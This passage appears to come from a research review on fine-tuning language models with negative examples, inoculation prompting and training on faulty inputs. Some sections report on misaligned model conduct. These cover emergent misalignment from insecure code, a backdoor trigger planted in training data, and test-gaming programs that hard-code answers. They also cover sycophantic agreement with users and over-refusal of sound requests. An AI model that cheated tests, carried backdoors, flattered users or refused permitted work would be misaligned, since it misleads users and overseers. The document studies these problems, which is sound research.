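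Pyrih and colleagues also used the held-out group to decide when to stop training. Every 250 steps, they tested the model on validation examples from that group, and they kept the version that improved most. The model didn't train on these examples, but using their labels to choose a version for the final test tends to make the results look slightly better than they would on a task with no labels to guide the choice. Llama's anomaly result didn't benefit from this. In that run they found no best version, presumably because none had improved on the untuned model, so they used the last one. A developer who saw those validation results would have had good reason not to deploy it.

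The merged data doesn't affect the discovery tests, where both models improved by 0.076 to 0.114. But fitness is a lenient measure. If it compares every step with itself and every other step, as the definition suggests, a graph with no connections would score 0.625 on a simple chain of four steps, the median number in the collection. The untuned models scored about the same. Pyrih and colleagues also found that tuned models produced fewer malformed answers, so some of the gain probably comes from better formatting.

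After tuning, 54.7 per cent of Llama's graphs and 62.2 per cent of Mistral's still contained at least one pair of steps in the wrong direction, the same kind of mistake as putting approval before review. This was the most common error for both models, even though both had trained on tens of thousands of examples about valid and invalid order, some of them inverted.

### Whether the inversions deserve the credit

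Pyrih and colleagues trained no version without the instructions about undesired behaviour, so their experiment can't support the claim about overfitting or the claim that these instructions prepare models for "the variance seen in practical applications". The tuned models differ from the untuned ones in everything they learned about processes, including the names of typical steps, the format of the answers and six wordings for each task. Mistral's gains could come from any of these, whether or not the inversions helped. For the same reason, Llama's decline doesn't show that the inversions are harmful.

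The differences between the three tests don't settle the question either. Llama's performance declined only in the test with the largest share of negative inversions in training, but that was also the only test for which it hadn't trained on labelled anomalies. Pyrih and colleagues did build requests for an invalid step, but these belonged to the anomaly tasks, so they were left out of the training data when anomaly detection was the test. They never measured whether asking a model for invalid steps helps it to recognise them in other tasks. They also acknowledge that they didn't test the models on real event logs, which contain noise and missing data.

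A model can also learn a lot about processes from ordinary pairs. In *INSTRUBPM*, Çelikmasat, Özgövde and Aydemir (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn written descriptions into process diagrams. On 180 descriptions from 15 fields of business, it produced more accurate structures than untuned open models and strong commercial ones. The ablations cover adapter settings and model compression, so they don't test the choice of training examples. Drawing a correct diagram from a description is also a different skill from noticing that a case is wrong.

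The missing control would not be difficult to run. In the anomaly test, about 9,100 of Llama's 61,160 training examples were negative inversions. These could be replaced with ordinary next-step examples, since the dataset has more than half a million, which would keep the amount of data the same. Another version could replace the positive inversions, which by the calculation above may matter more for a model that tends to answer "valid". The results for each run should include the share of valid cases accepted and the share of anomalies caught, because a change in macro F1 alone could come from either bias or ability. Training Llama for one pass over this data took 13 hours on a single graphics processor, so a control run of three passes would take about 39 hours.

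## Bad examples in the prompt, behind a warning or on request

To teach a model that approval must not come before review, a developer can show it the wrong order in several ways. The effect depends on where the wrong order appears.

| Position of the wrong order | Prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | List the steps for an application. A wrong answer would be: register, approve, review. | Register, review, approve |
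| Behind a warning | List the steps for an application. | Do not do this: register, approve, review |
| On request | List the steps for an application in a wrong order. | Register, approve, review |

When the wrong order is in a masked prompt, the loss covers only the correct answer, so the model may use the mistake as context but isn't trained to write it.

Behind a warning, the mistake is part of the target. Let $x$ be the prompt, $w$ the warning and $b$ the wrong order. The loss then splits into two parts:

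$$-\log P(w,b\mid x)=-\log P(w\mid x)-\log P(b\mid x,w)$$

Training makes the model more likely to open with a warning and more likely to follow a warning with the wrong order. The loss has no term for what the model writes without a warning, so the model could treat the warning as a sign of bad material and still produce that material constantly. Suppose that before training the model opens with a warning 1 per cent of the time, gives the wrong order after half of its warnings, and gives it in 10 per cent of its other answers. The wrong order then appears in 10.4 per cent of all answers. If training raises the first two figures to 90 per cent and leaves the third unchanged, the wrong order appears in 82 per cent.

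When the prompt requests a wrong order, the words that mark the order as wrong are in the prompt, which the model is not trained to predict. Training raises only the probability of the wrong order given that request. Users who never ask for a wrong order may therefore never see one, if the model distinguishes prompts that request it from prompts that don't.

### Loss on the prompt

These distinctions depend on masking the prompt out of the loss. If the prompt also carries loss, the model learns to write a wrong order that appears there. It learns to do so after the words "A wrong answer would be" and in the user's part of the conversation, so the mistake may rarely appear in the model's own answers. But the builder can no longer rely on the mask to exclude it from training.

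Shi and colleagues' results were already a reason to put some loss on the prompt when answers are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained two LLaMA models on three datasets with ten weights on the prompt loss, from 0 (masked) to 1 (unmasked). For the dataset with short answers, which averaged 15 tokens against 179 for the prompts, masking the prompt almost always gave the worst score on the tests that showed a trend, and the best weight overall was about 0.24. For the two datasets with long answers, they found no significant relationship between the weight and performance.

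When answers are short, a small loss weight on the prompt tokens is enough to change what the model mostly learns. At a weight of 0.24, the 179 prompt tokens together count about three times as much as the 15 answer tokens. If those prompts contained bad examples, the model would be trained substantially on them.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short dataset by input inversion, rewriting examples with long answers so that the model had to predict the prompt. This moved the long answers into the new prompts, so unmasking those prompts trained the model to write long answers again. This may explain why the weight changed scores by around twenty points on tests that ask for long answers, but by less than two on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

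### Bad examples that the model only reads

Instructions for human annotators often show mistakes to avoid. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, collected such instructions for 61 tasks in the Natural Instructions dataset. In one task, annotators had to write questions about how long an event lasts. For the sentence "He spent two hours on his homework", the instructions give "How long did he do his homework?" as a bad example and explain that the sentence already contains the answer.

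Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They also gave the instructions to GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

| Model and test | With bad examples | Without bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| BART, 12 random tasks | 32 | 35 |
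| BART, all answer-writing tasks held out | 19 | 21 |
| BART, one dataset held out | 37 | 37 |
| BART, one task held out | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-3, 12 random tasks | 24 | 44 |

GPT-3 scored 20 points lower when the prompt contained bad examples. This is probably because good and bad examples had the same layout, an input followed by an output, and a model that continues patterns can copy either kind. BART, which was trained on such prompts, lost at most three points. Bad examples also make the prompt longer, which could explain part of the drop in scores.

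Written advice on what to avoid worked better than bad examples. Adding a "things to avoid" passage to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's average score from 20 to 25. But almost all of the gain came from tasks that ask for a small change to a text, where the score rose from 34 to 58. On classification, the score fell from 7 to 4. The random test set has only two tasks of each type, so most of the gain comes from two tasks.

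*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 757 English training tasks and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. With a task definition and two good examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.3 on unfamiliar tasks. A version trained and tested with two bad examples added also scored 54.3. Adding explanations of the examples lowered the score to 52.6. Wang and colleagues write that negative examples help slightly, but these scores show no benefit.

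The models trained with and without bad examples each scored 53.5 when tested on the other's prompts, 0.8 points lower than on their own. This suggests that familiarity with the layout mattered more than the content of the bad examples. Ordinary instruction tuning was also enough to prevent a loss like GPT-3's, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

Models of that period used surprisingly little of the instructions they read. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, labelled each part of the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, removed one type of content at a time and retrained the models. These are ROUGE-L scores on unfamiliar tasks for the largest model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters:

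| Task definition | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 |
| Without additional details and constraints | 52.2 |
| Without the labels and their meanings | 43.9 |
| Complete, with the words shuffled | 48.6 |
| Task category, domain and list of labels only | 53.2 |
| None | 44.3 |

The additional details and constraints, which would include most advice on what to avoid, made up 44 per cent of the text. Removing them lowered this model's score by 1.5 points and did not clearly lower the scores of two smaller ones. Yin and colleagues also used an automatic procedure that cut about 60 per cent of the words and raised the score by around three points. The procedure kept only cuts that didn't lower performance, so some of that gain comes from selection. The retrained models are stronger evidence, and suggest that a warning in the prompt may have done little because the models barely used it.

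These results are several years old, and Yin and colleagues already found that the larger model used the details more. The tests also measured performance on ordinary tasks, and a bad example in the prompt might help a model judge doubtful cases without improving its ROUGE-L score.

### Vulnerable code behind a warning

Programming guides often print insecure code under a heading such as "DO NOT USE". In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested what a model learns from such examples. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary code mixed with different kinds of material about vulnerabilities. He then asked the model for code prone to vulnerabilities, such as database queries, and counted the vulnerable outputs.

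| Material added to the training data | Vulnerable outputs | Equivalent out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 5 |
| Vulnerable code, presented as correct | 83.3% | 25 |
| The same kind of code, with warnings | 76.7% | 23 |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 10 |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% | 7 |
| Additional secure code | 10.0% | 3 |

The model wrote vulnerable code far more often after training on the warned examples than before. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what text usually follows a context without learning why that text is there. The training loss would lead us to expect the same when the text is in the target.

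He also describes the warned and unwarned conditions as statistically indistinguishable, but this is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect. All six rates correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so he probably took about 30 samples per condition. (That sample size doesn't fit his figure of 12 per cent for outputs containing warning text after training on prose, because 12 per cent of 30 isn't a whole number.) With samples of that size, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. Even if the warnings had prevented a good deal of the damage, the test would probably not have detected it.

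Prose without code doubled the baseline rate, from 5 outputs out of 30 to 10, but that difference could easily be chance. The difference between prose and code with a warning, 10 against 23, is much harder to explain by chance. Teaching a model about a vulnerability is therefore less risky if the target describes it in prose than if the target includes the vulnerable code.

After training on warned code, the model included the warning in every output. In the notation above, $P(w\mid x)$ had risen to 1 and $P(b\mid x,w)$ was 0.767. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would write without the warning. Labelled insecure code is still bad for a user who wanted a working query, but it is different from insecure code presented as safe. Blocking the warning phrase during generation would show whether the model had also become more likely to write vulnerable code without it.

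The warnings appeared every time, which is odd because Enkhbayar describes the vulnerable material as a small fraction of the training data. A model that matched those proportions would usually write ordinary code. The clean examples may have covered different kinds of request, so that database queries and logins appeared in training mainly with warnings attached. If so, the model was trained on few or no secure answers to the questions in the test. Pairing each example that carries a warning with a secure answer to the same request might give a different result.

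The study has a single author, covers one subject area and uses one small model for its behavioural tests. Its advice to treat all training text as a possible positive example is sensible for targets but goes too far for masked prompts, because the loss doesn't train the model to write the text in them.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Some instruction datasets train a model to give wrong answers on request. Natural Instructions, for example, has eight tasks that ask for an incorrect answer, usually to serve as a wrong option in a quiz. The hope is that the model will associate wrong answers with these requests and not give them otherwise.

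Research on a different problem gives some support for this. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become misaligned far beyond programming, for example by promoting anti-human views, a result known as emergent misalignment. The effect was reduced in a control model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompt, leave the response unchanged, and remove the instruction at test time.

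Their simplest experiment used maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from this data. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompts called for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the trait less surprising. For a token with probability $p$, cross-entropy pushes up the token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary question, and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. Then $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push is about a twentieth as large. The model can fit the Spanish words by following the instruction, without learning to answer in Spanish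 when it isn't told to. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

Several tests support this. Neither a meaningless string nor an instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour reduced emergent misalignment, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough to reduce it. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

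In the emergent misalignment tests, the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, but the models still wrote insecure code when the line was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction targeted malice rather than insecure code.

A more specific request can reduce the habit too. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a study also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on programs that pass a visible test by hard-coding its answer and fail on other inputs. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model cheat less at test time and write correct programs more often. With two of the four requests they tried, the model did better than before training. Requests unrelated to cheating worked much less well. Asking for a general solution at test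 time, without changing the training prompts, was also less effective than any of the four.

Wichers and colleagues expected the best instructions to be those that bring out the bad behaviour most strongly before training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was this same Qwen model, which did not cheat under any of the instructions before training. The instructions still worked, so a model doesn't have to follow them at the start for them to work. Wichers and colleagues point out that the model had no instruction tuning. It may have learned to follow the instructions early in training, after which they could account for the cheating.

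### Tags that separate good and bad attempts

A request works through its meaning, but an arbitrary tag can also work if the training data contains both good and bad examples. Renxi Wang and colleagues' *Learning From Failure* (2024) applies this to agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. Their method, negative-aware training, adds different text to the prompt for successful and failed attempts and trains the model on both. At test time, the prompt includes the text used for successful attempts. Failed attempts usually contain many reasonable actions, and the tag lets the model learn from these while still distinguishing failures from successes.

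If half of the attempts fail, a tag that marks the failures can reduce the loss by up to 0.693 nats per attempt, the information in one even yes-or-no choice. A tag that every example carries does not reduce the loss, which may be why the meaningless string failed in Tan and colleagues' test. In another of their experiments, 6,000 examples of insecure code had a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code did not. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. They designed the experiment to demonstrate a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data, but it also shows that a meaningless tag can separate good and bad behaviour.

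Negative objective inversion has both advantages, because the request names the mistake and the dataset contains similar requests for valid steps. This training should encourage the model to give invalid steps only to users who ask for them.

### When the behaviour escapes the request

After inoculation, other prompts can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for misalignment. They saw similar patterns in models trained with the educational context, and call some of these results mysterious. If a bank trained an assistant on forged documents "for fraud training", an innocent question about forgery might resemble the training prompt enough to bring the behaviour back.

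Small changes in the training instruction can also greatly weaken the effect. In a test by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. This difference is hard to predict from the wording, so a builder has to test each instruction.

Requests for valid and invalid steps also have very similar wording. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, studied text encoders, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. One widely used encoder rated "Global warming is real" as slightly more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, it ranked the documents correctly for both queries only 8 per cent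 of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. An encoder that ignores the negation gets nearly every pair wrong because it ranks the same document higher for both queries.

Truong and colleagues then trained the encoder to move each sentence away from its negation and closer to a cautious version of itself. Its score on the search test rose to 41 per cent, while its average on general tests fell from 58.8 to 57.1. This is only indirect evidence that a request for a valid step might trigger an invalid one, because encoders differ from models that generate text and the loss compares sentences directly, unlike the cross-entropy used in instruction tuning. But it is a reason to include both requests in the training data and test them against each other.

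The loss mask matters here as well. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version of inoculation that adds one of three instructions, such as "Show malice in your answers", to the user's first message and computes the loss on every token, so the model also learns to predict the malicious request. This may do no harm in a normal chat, where the user writes that part. But if the model continued a text freely, it could write the request itself and then carry it out, much as Enkhbayar's model wrote its own warning before the vulnerable code.

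### Users who are always right

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In every example, the user proposes a correct solution, and the model praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. The data contains no false statements, but the model learns to agree with users who are wrong, which is the problem that anomalous examples are supposed to solve.

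Wichers and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompts stating that the user's solution was correct. Most versions of this sentence made the model agree less with wrong solutions at test time, both on these problems and on other tasks, though usually with slightly lower accuracy on the original problems. The sentence gives the model a reason to agree, so training does less to teach it that users are always right. Telling the model to say that the user is correct worked poorly, as did asking it to praise the user. A warning in the test prompt that the user might be mistaken, used instead of the training sentence, reduced agreement only slightly.

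The method needs no negative examples, but the builder has to notice the assumption hidden in the data. For the clerk's applications, the training prompts could state that every case has been checked and is in the right order. That statement would have to be true of the training cases, and it wouldn't teach the model how to respond to a case in the wrong order. Nobody appears to have tried this on process data.

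## Faulty inputs paired with the right response

The most direct way to prepare a model for prompts that put steps in the wrong order is to train it on such prompts, with the right reply as the target. One example is the clerk's question about how long to wait between approving an application and reviewing it.

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018, is the best-known early example. In the original SQuAD, every passage contained the answer to its question. Version 2.0 added questions that the passage seems to answer but doesn't, and the model has to leave those unanswered. Researchers have since applied the idea to images, mathematics and software tools.

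### Building the examples

Researchers usually make faulty inputs by damaging sound ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), which covers models that can call software tools such as a weather service, deletes a detail in the user's request that the tool needs. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the request unchanged and removes the right tool from the list available to the model.

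The sound original should stay in the data as a twin. If every faulty question about applications mentions approval and no sound one does, the model can learn to object to the word "approval". The question "After registering an application, how long should the clerk wait before reviewing it?" prevents this, because it has almost the same words as the faulty version and deserves an ordinary answer. Some edits leave a cue even with a twin. Deleting the context makes a problem shorter, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to reject short questions. (Kirichenko and colleagues use theirs only for testing.)

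An edit can also fail to create a fault, as when "Can you see a cat and a door frame?" becomes "Can you see a cat and a pillar?" and the photograph happens to contain a pillar. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, guard against this by mixing the true item with the false ones and asking another model to pick it out. If the model can't, they suspect that a supposedly false item is also in the picture and generate new false items. Ross and colleagues checked part of their data by hand and estimate that 92 per cent of the questions and 94 per cent of the answers are good. *EARS* (2026) also cautions that artificially altered requests may not resemble the faulty requests real users make.

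The builder then has to write the reply. A fixed phrase is easy to grade. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the model abstains with the exact words "I don't know", so a program can count abstentions without a judge. But a clerk who has the steps in the wrong order needs to be told what is wrong. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore trains and tests clarification as well as abstention. It also removes the option "I don't know" from a multiple-choice test, because a question with that option has a correct answer.

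### The cost of false alarms

A model that learns to object to faulty inputs may also object to correct ones. XSTest, a test set from 2023, measures the equivalent mistake in safety, called over-refusal, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

Because most inputs are sound, a small rise in the false alarm rate can outweigh a large gain in detection. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are faulty, and training raises detection of faults from 40 to 90 per cent and false alarms on sound inputs from 1 to 5 per cent, the model detects 10 more faulty inputs but wrongly flags about 39 more sound ones.

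| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inputs caught, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Sound inputs rejected, out of 980 | 10 | 49 |
| Objections that are justified | 45% | 27% |
| Inputs handled correctly | 97.8% | 94.9% |

The model catches 10 more faulty inputs but also rejects about 39 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a faulty input does about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That may be true of an approval without a review, but not of a mistake in a question about opening hours.

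On a test with 500 faulty and 500 sound inputs, the same change would raise the share handled correctly from 69.5 to 92.5 per cent. A developer who saw only this test would think the model had improved greatly, even though the office would get more wrong responses than before.

The share of faults matters in training too. If some feature is ten times as common in faulty inputs as in sound ones, then by Bayes' rule

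$$\frac{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{feature})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{feature})}=10\times\frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

In a dataset split evenly between faulty and sound inputs, an input with this feature is faulty 91 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 53 per cent when 10 per cent of inputs are faulty, and to 17 per cent when 2 per cent are. A model that has learned the even split will therefore object to inputs with this feature in the office, where five out of six of them are sound. But an even split also trains the model most strongly to read its input, so the builder has to balance the two effects.

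One way to avoid this is to let the operator choose the level of caution later. The prompts in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* include a sentence that encodes the reward for abstaining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.8 makes abstaining the better choice whenever the model has less than an 80 per cent chance of being right.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

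Models that answer questions about images used to say "Yes" to almost anything. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, blamed training data that asked only about things the picture contained. On one set of yes-or-no questions about objects, LLaVA had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.66, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "Yes" on an evenly split test.

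LRV-Instruction is a dataset of 400,000 instructions that GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of images. The faulty instructions mention an object that isn't there, give a real object the wrong attribute, or get a fact such as a name or date wrong. Ten experts examined 500 examples and found 85 per cent of the responses acceptable. If the rest of the data is similar, about 60,000 responses are unacceptable.

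Training on this data raised the accuracy of mPLUG-Owl, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.55 to 0.78 on the negative questions of MME, an outside test. Accuracy on the positive questions also rose, from 0.62 to 0.69, so this test shows no over-refusal. The new data replaced part of the model's old training data and covered more kinds of task, which Liu and colleagues credit for the gain on positive questions. Some of the gain on negative questions may have the same cause.

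They also varied the ratio of sound to faulty instructions and had the model answer "Yes" or "No". Accuracy on sound inputs was 0.95 with twice as many sound instructions as faulty ones, 0.92 with equal numbers, and 0.87 with twice as many faulty ones. A model trained only on faulty instructions had an accuracy of 0.10 on sound inputs. Accuracy on faulty inputs rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 with twice as many sound instructions to above 0.8 with equal numbers.

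Liu and colleagues conclude that equal numbers of sound and faulty inputs work best for both kinds, but their figures show a trade-off. In the office with 20 faults per 1,000 inputs, moving from a two-to-one ratio to equal numbers would catch between 4 and 8 more faults but reject about 29 more sound inputs. Equal numbers look best on a test that gives sound and faulty inputs similar weight.

### Requests that no tool can meet

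Models that call tools face a similar problem. They should decline a request that none of the listed tools can meet, but their training data usually contains a suitable tool. Lin and colleagues found that as they trained small models to call functions more accurately, the models became worse at detecting when no function fitted. They added 7,500 examples to a set of 60,000. In the added examples, the correct function was missing from the options and the target output was an empty list.

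Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share that had no suitable function. As that share rose, the model got better at detecting irrelevant functions but worse at ordinary function calling. The overall score was highest at about 10 per cent, though they warn that the best share may differ for other models and data.

Their 7-billion-parameter model, Hammer, wasn't especially good at declining. It got 72.9 per cent of the irrelevant cases right, compared with 79.8 per cent for xLAM, a model of the same size that they say was trained on the original 60,000 examples. Hammer did better when a suitable function was available (92.7 against 80.5 per cent), but that gap is probably five questions, since all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/41. The two models also started from different base models, so this comparison can't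 isolate the effect of the added examples.

Ross and colleagues distinguish four responses to a request: calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, saying that the tools can't help, and answering directly. They chose requests that need a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. They had a model write requests related to the tool, which makes the mismatches between request and tool subtle. For instance, a user might ask for grades when the model can search only student records.

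They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on existing tool data, with and without their own examples. The best mixture had two examples of tool use for every one in which the model should decline or ask for a detail. The first column below is macro F1 on their own test. The other columns are percentages from the Berkeley leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The irrelevant tools in that test usually have little to do with the request.

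| Training | Choosing the right response | Declining irrelevant tools | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, existing data | 29.7 | 41.1 | 57.9 |
| 4B, with When2Call examples | 48.1 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| 8B, existing data | 31.9 | 36.3 | 62.2 |
| 8B, with When2Call examples | 49.4 | 61.0 | 57.5 |

Both models became much better at declining requests that no tool suited, but made fewer correct tool calls. Ross and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive caution. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain of 26.4 points outweighs the loss of 6.2 only if at least 19 per cent of requests have no suitable tool, assuming both mistakes are equally bad. Preference optimisation, which shows the model a worse response alongside the right one, avoided the loss in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one.

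The best share of faulty inputs was about a tenth for Lin and colleagues, a third for Ross and colleagues and a half for Liu and colleagues. Each team chose its ratio using its own tests, and weighting those tests differently could change which ratio came out best. A builder who knows roughly how often users make faulty requests should weight the tests to match before choosing a ratio.

### One false detail among true ones

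A fault is harder to notice when the rest of the input is correct. Xiao and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B, a recent model for images, about increasingly detailed scenes with one false element. On one of their two datasets, its accuracy fell from about 80 per cent for a single object to about 20 per cent for the most detailed descriptions.

Their main test pairs each faulty question with a sound version of it and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Each question has five options, so random guessing gets both right 4 per cent of the time. This is a better test than accuracy on faulty inputs alone, because a model can't do well by always objecting or by never objecting.

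They built up to 160,000 training examples from image captions, with both sound and faulty questions. Each example had a good answer and a bad one for preference optimisation. They also tried ordinary supervised training on the good answers. These results are for the model with 8 billion parameters. The first four columns give the percentage of pairs correct on the same dataset. RePOPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is in the picture, and MMStar measures general ability.

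| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| Supervised, faulty questions only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| Supervised, both kinds | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| Preference, faulty questions only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| Preference, both kinds | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

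Supervised training on faulty questions alone lowered the RePOPE score by 22.4 points, probably because the model learned to say no. Adding the sound questions restored that score, which is good evidence for keeping a sound counterpart for each faulty question. But even with both kinds of question, supervised training still halved the share of correct pairs about objects and lowered general ability by almost five points.

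Xiao and colleagues don't explain why. Most of the training answers follow fixed templates, and the supervised model may have learned the templates too closely to handle multiple-choice questions. But Liu and colleagues used supervised training successfully on older, weaker models, which had less ability to lose than a strong model does when trained on many formulaic answers.

The models showed no general over-refusal after preference training. Xiao and colleagues trained four models, and each model's average score across six tests of general ability rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. More than half of InternVL3.5-14B's 1.4-point gain came from one test, NaturalBench, so the safest reading is that general ability didn't suffer.

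### Scrambled instructions with ordinary answers

Some builders damage the input but leave the target unchanged, so the model learns to answer despite the fault instead of reporting it. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three instruction datasets with 122,806 examples in total. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed common words such as "the", or added spelling mistakes, usually affecting about a quarter of the words. The share of noisy instructions was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

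The effects were mostly small. These are the scores on BIG-Bench Hard when every test instruction was noisy:

| Model | No tuning | Clean instructions | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

Of the four models, only Qwen 7B fits the argument about brittleness. Tuning on clean instructions made it worse at handling noisy ones, and including noisy instructions in training prevented nearly all of the loss. In the other three models, tuning on clean instructions improved performance on noisy ones, and adding noise to the training instructions changed that performance by less than a point.

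The GSM8K results look wrong. The untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9 with clean instructions and 42.7 when all were noisy, so it should score about 71 when a quarter are noisy. The reported score is 12.5, and it rises as more instructions become noisy. The clean questions in the mixed sets seem to have contributed almost nothing to the scores.

Noise of this kind is risky when word order carries the meaning. Shuffling "May review come before approve?" can produce "May approve come before review?", still with the target "True". The model would then learn that approval may come first. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem when they replaced function names with random strings. They made the same replacements in the target and left the function descriptions intact, so the model could still find the right function, but only by reading its description. In a small experiment, replacing more of the names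 slowed learning on the training dataset but improved results on a different one.

### How well models abstain

AbstentionBench brings together 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise or lack a necessary detail. Others have no known answer, depend on opinion or recent events, or leave the user's intention unclear. Another language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgements matched human labels for 88 per cent of a sample. Among the 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, size made almost no difference to how often they abstained when they should.

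Unlike Inverse IFEval, the study by Kirichenko and colleagues tests a model before tuning. They tracked Tülu 3 through training, using the versions its developers published after each stage. Supervised tuning and preference training generally improved abstention, but supervised tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The researchers suspect that the tuning data contained few such questions. If so, sound examples taught the model to accept one kind of faulty input, although tuning helped with most of the others.

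Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they came from, including on mathematics. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they then gave a definite answer, as Claude did with the empty cup. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that such models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable, but their responses don't reflect them. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, so a developer can try that before further training.

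Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on missed abstentions because they found few unwarranted ones. That finding may not hold where faults are rare. In the invented office, only 27 per cent of the more cautious model's objections are right, but 95 per cent would be right on a test where half the inputs were faulty.

AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1, but newer models have similar weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading models instructions for a robot along with an image. They abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object was missing, but in only 2.6 per cent when the instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning made GPT 5.4 abstain less often. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models lagged further behind their instruction-tuned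 versions on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

### Faults that were missing from training

No builder can anticipate every fault, so it matters whether training on some kinds of fault helps with others. Xiao and colleagues tested this most directly by training InternVL3.5-8B on one kind of question at a time, always with 160,000 preference examples, and evaluating it on all four. The untuned scores are the same as in the earlier table.

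| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
| Objects | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 |
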